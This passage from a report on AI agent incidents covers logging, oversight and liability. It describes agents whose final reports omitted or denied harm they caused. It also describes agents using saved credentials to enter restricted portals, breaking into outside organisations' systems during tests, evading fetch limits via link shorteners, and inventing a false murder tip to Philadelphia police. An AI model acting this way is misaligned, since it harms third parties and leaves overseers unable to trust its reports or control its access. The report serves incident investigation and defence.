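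More detailed US guidance is unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the institute's catalogue of security controls to AI. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use that term for AI. In October, the project still listed single agents and groups of agents among its proposed use cases. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. Because the draft deals with attacks, it will probably be less useful against an agent that picks the wrong database without being attacked.

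CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns that attackers are using agents to break into US government bodies and critical infrastructure faster and on a larger scale. It urges organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates promptly, adopt logins that resist phishing and apply least privilege. Of these measures, only least privilege would do much to stop an organisation's own agent from deleting its database.

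## Can an operator tell what an agent did, and who is responsible for it?

When a safeguard fails, the operator has to find out what the agent changed and why before deciding how to prevent a repeat. Ordinary system logs often lack this information because engineers designed them for people and scripts.

Suppose a database log shows that Alice's account deleted a table at 2:14 a.m. Alice may have typed the command, or a script she wrote years ago may have run it. Her agent may have deleted the table because she asked it to free some space, because it confused two names, or because it followed an instruction in a stranger's support ticket. A thief may have used her password. The log entry would be the same in each case.

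When an agent uses a person's login, it can be unclear which of them acted. For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues recreated a case from Australia. Authorities there began investigating in September 2026 because an OpenAI agent had got into official health portals, which included statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The five models tested used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the recreated portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and entered it in none of the 30 control sessions. A real portal's log would probably attribute such a visit to the account's owner.

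If each agent has its own account, the log separates the agent's actions from its user's, but it doesn't show why the agent ran a command. To work that out, the operator needs the task, the conversation and the material the agent had read. A different program usually stores those, perhaps on an employee's laptop.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

Many operators will look first at the agent's closing message. In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues report that this message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%).

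The percentages cover only sessions that ended in harm, so they don't measure how often agents give false reports in normal work. They also don't show that the agents intended to deceive, because the models in these tests rarely recognised the danger, and an agent that never recognised it can't report what it destroyed. The figures combine omissions with denials, although a denial can do more damage. If Lemkin had believed Replit's agent about the rollback, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

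The explanation an agent gives when its owner questions it later is also weak evidence. The model writes it from whatever remains of the conversation, and a plausible reason may not be what led to the action. Wang and colleagues therefore used a program to check the system instead, and operators can do the same with little effort. A nightly job that counts the rows in each important table would reveal a large deletion, whatever the agent had reported.

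### What a useful record contains

According to Wang and colleagues, incident reports rarely include the model and its version, the agent's standing instructions, the program around the model, the earlier conversation or the tool result just before the harmful action. Without these details, an incident may be impossible to explain. Eleven of the researchers' rebuilds of reported incidents that at first caused no harm lacked a product detail missing from the report. For example, some products automatically load images in an agent's reply, which can send data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. After the researchers added the missing details, 8 of the 11 caused harm.

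The table combines these gaps with others from the incidents described earlier.

| What to record | Question it can answer | Case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity and the person who gave it the task | Did a person or an agent act? | Agents published screenshots under employees' accounts |
| The model's version, the agent program and the standing instructions | Would the same set-up do this again? | Public reports of the Kiro outage leave out most of these |
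| The whole conversation, including anything the program later shortened | What had the user requested or forbidden? | Yue's agent may have lost her instruction to wait |
| Everything the agent read before it acted | Did outside text influence it? | A bug report's title misled Cline's agent |
| Each tool call with its target, credential and result | What changed, and which permission allowed it? | PocketOS's agent used a token meant for web domains |
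| Each approval request as the person saw it | What did the person agree to? | Grigorev thought he was approving the removal of duplicates |
| The state of the system before and after | What is missing? | Replit's agent gave a false account of the damage |

The agent should not be able to edit or delete the record of its actions. The program around the model can send each entry to a separate system, using a credential that only permits adding entries. In a homelab, a second computer is enough to serve as that system.

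A complete record is also a security risk, because tool results may contain passwords and customers' data. The flaw in Azure's agent exposed the same kind of material to eavesdroppers. Operators therefore have to mask credentials before storing the record and restrict who can read it. An investigator must still be able to tell which credential the agent used, so operators can replace each one with a short label that doesn't reveal the password.

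### Access that nobody noticed for months

Records help only if somebody examines them. On 15 October 2026, CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, published a warning in its *Advisories* and rated it critical. Several AI companies had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The models had exceeded their tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the affected organisations had detected the access.

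The agents got in with credentials and connection settings exposed in configuration files and public code, and through cloud roles with overly broad permissions. That may be why nobody noticed, since a login with a valid credential can look like normal work. The organisations could at best see which records an account had opened, while the AI companies held the transcripts that could show why the agent opened them. Because the disclosures were voluntary, the known cases are only those that an AI company found and chose to report.

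CERT-In also describes criminals who used open-source agents to attack Indian organisations for money. These agents cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. A monthly log review would come too late to stop such an attack.

Even a company with full transcripts can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found these transcripts in August, while preparing material for METR.

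The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. Claude may have missed some, as the earlier search had, but this search was much broader and found all the known cases.

The victim of the January break-in could have lost its own evidence by the time Anthropic found the case in August, at least 182 days later. CERT-In's 2022 directions, for example, require organisations in India to keep logs for 180 days.

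### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious behaviour on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a token or fee that restricted access to data. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.

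Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. It notified the agencies but did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names it is hard for outsiders to check the company's assessment.

An AI model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police's site for unsolved murders on 18 July while Anthropic was testing it on randomly selected websites, according to *PPD receives false unsolved homicide report from Anthropic AI model* (KYW Newsradio, 2026). *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic's Claude AI Sends Fake Murder Tip To Philadelphia Police* (Charles, 2026) reports that the model had invented an eyewitness account. The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about the case.

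*Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* (O'Mara, 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and tell the police. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026). If an officer had taken the tip seriously, the department could have spent those months following a false lead.

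The agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip had been told to invent sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* (2026). It was not clearly disobeying anyone, so a search for failed tasks or broken rules might have missed the tip. The instructions should have ruled out submitting forms on real sites, or the test should have used copies of the sites. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

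### When people wrongly blame the agent

Poor records can also lead people to blame an agent for something it didn't do. When a Swedish broadcaster lost a finished season of a show, headlines blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster found that human error was the cause. A company that acted on the headlines might have restricted its agents without fixing the faulty human procedure.

Such reversals seem to be rare among published incidents. Wang and colleagues could check 246 of their 253 reports against a more detailed source, and only 2 conflicted with it. But that source was often a company's or victim's own account, and either may have reasons to blame one party over another. A person who approved a bad command can blame the agent, and a company that sells the agent can blame its user, as Amazon did over Kiro. So more than 2 of the reports probably blame the wrong party.

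### Who may be responsible

At least four parties can contribute to the harm an agent does. The operator chooses the task and the permissions. The agent's maker writes the program that carries out tool calls and asks for confirmation. The model's developer trains the model that picks the action, and a service provider supplies the interface that accepts the action. One company can have several of these roles. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic developed the model and ran the test.

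In the PocketOS case, PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway had these roles. According to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), PocketOS's founder blamed the other three companies, but many people online blamed him. The title quotes one of them and means "It's entirely this guy's fault".

Responsibility for a loss rarely lies with one party, because any of several changes could have prevented it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the break-ins during security tests partly on a configuration error that connected an outside partner's test environment to the internet. Anthropic also accepts that its own operational security failed, and it faults the model for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

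Such an analysis shows what to repair but doesn't determine who has to pay for the damage. An agent can't own money or appear in court, so the cost falls on people or companies. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him false information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was small and doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a company can't avoid a customer's claim by blaming its software.

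The operator may then try to recover the money from the agent's maker, which depends mainly on the contract. Standard software terms usually promise little about results and limit damages, often to about what the customer paid over the previous year. Under that limit, a developer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much data the agent had deleted. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Depending on the country, courts may also refuse to apply a limit in cases such as gross negligence.

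Private individuals in the European Union may soon have a stronger claim. A directive adopted in 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if the victim can't prove negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data unless they used it professionally. A homelab owner who lost family photos might therefore have a claim, while a company that lost its bookings would not. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which includes many homelab projects.

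The owner would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. If the owner presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't disclose it. An agent's records may therefore be useful as evidence in court as well as for repairs.

### The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act

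The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make companies that develop AI models liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The rule would help victims like the Indian organisations, which had no contract with the AI companies whose models read their records. It would also give developers, the only ones who can retrain the model, a financial reason to prevent such behaviour.

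But operators control much of what makes an agent dangerous. In ROGUE-AI, harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. If developers had to pay for every loss, operators would have less reason to separate test databases from live ones or to remove old tokens. Making developers liable only for third parties' losses would partly avoid this, because an operator that lost its own data would still have to rely on its contracts for compensation.

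Courts would also have to decide which actions were unintended. Anthropic did not intend to send the police a false tip, but its instructions told the model to make up tasks on real websites. When the developer and the operator are different companies, they may disagree about whether the model or the instructions caused the harm. A complete record of the session would then be the best evidence.

### Is an agent like an employee?

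Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point in a task.

Comparing an agent to a trusted employee is useful because companies already limit the damage that such an employee can do. They give each employee a separate account, require a second person for dangerous changes and revoke access when someone leaves. These controls work against both mistakes and attacks, and a company can use them without first deciding whether the model is trustworthy.

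Some of the controls companies use for employees work less well on agents. An employee may be careful because they could be fired for a serious mistake, but that threat doesn't apply to an agent. Replacing the agent with a new session of the same model changes little if the new session gets the same task and permissions. Companies also look for employees who log in at odd hours or open unusually many files, but this is normal for an agent that works through the night.

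Employees' mistakes are also more varied than agents'. Two agents running the same model may both overlook a problem that a second engineer with different experience might notice. The screenshot leak spread so widely partly because many agents had found the same bad solution. A second agent is therefore a weaker check than a second person, especially if it runs on the same model as the first.

Stopping an agent mid-task also requires somebody to react in time, and at PocketOS they would have had nine seconds. A stop button can reduce the damage from a long attack or a slow clean-up, but only a limit set beforehand would help against a single destructive command.

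An agent is easier to investigate than an employee in one respect, because an operator with a complete record can rerun the same model from the moment before a mistake. The ROGUE-AI researchers did so in their rebuilds, using an isolated copy of the system. This works only while the developer still offers that version of the model.
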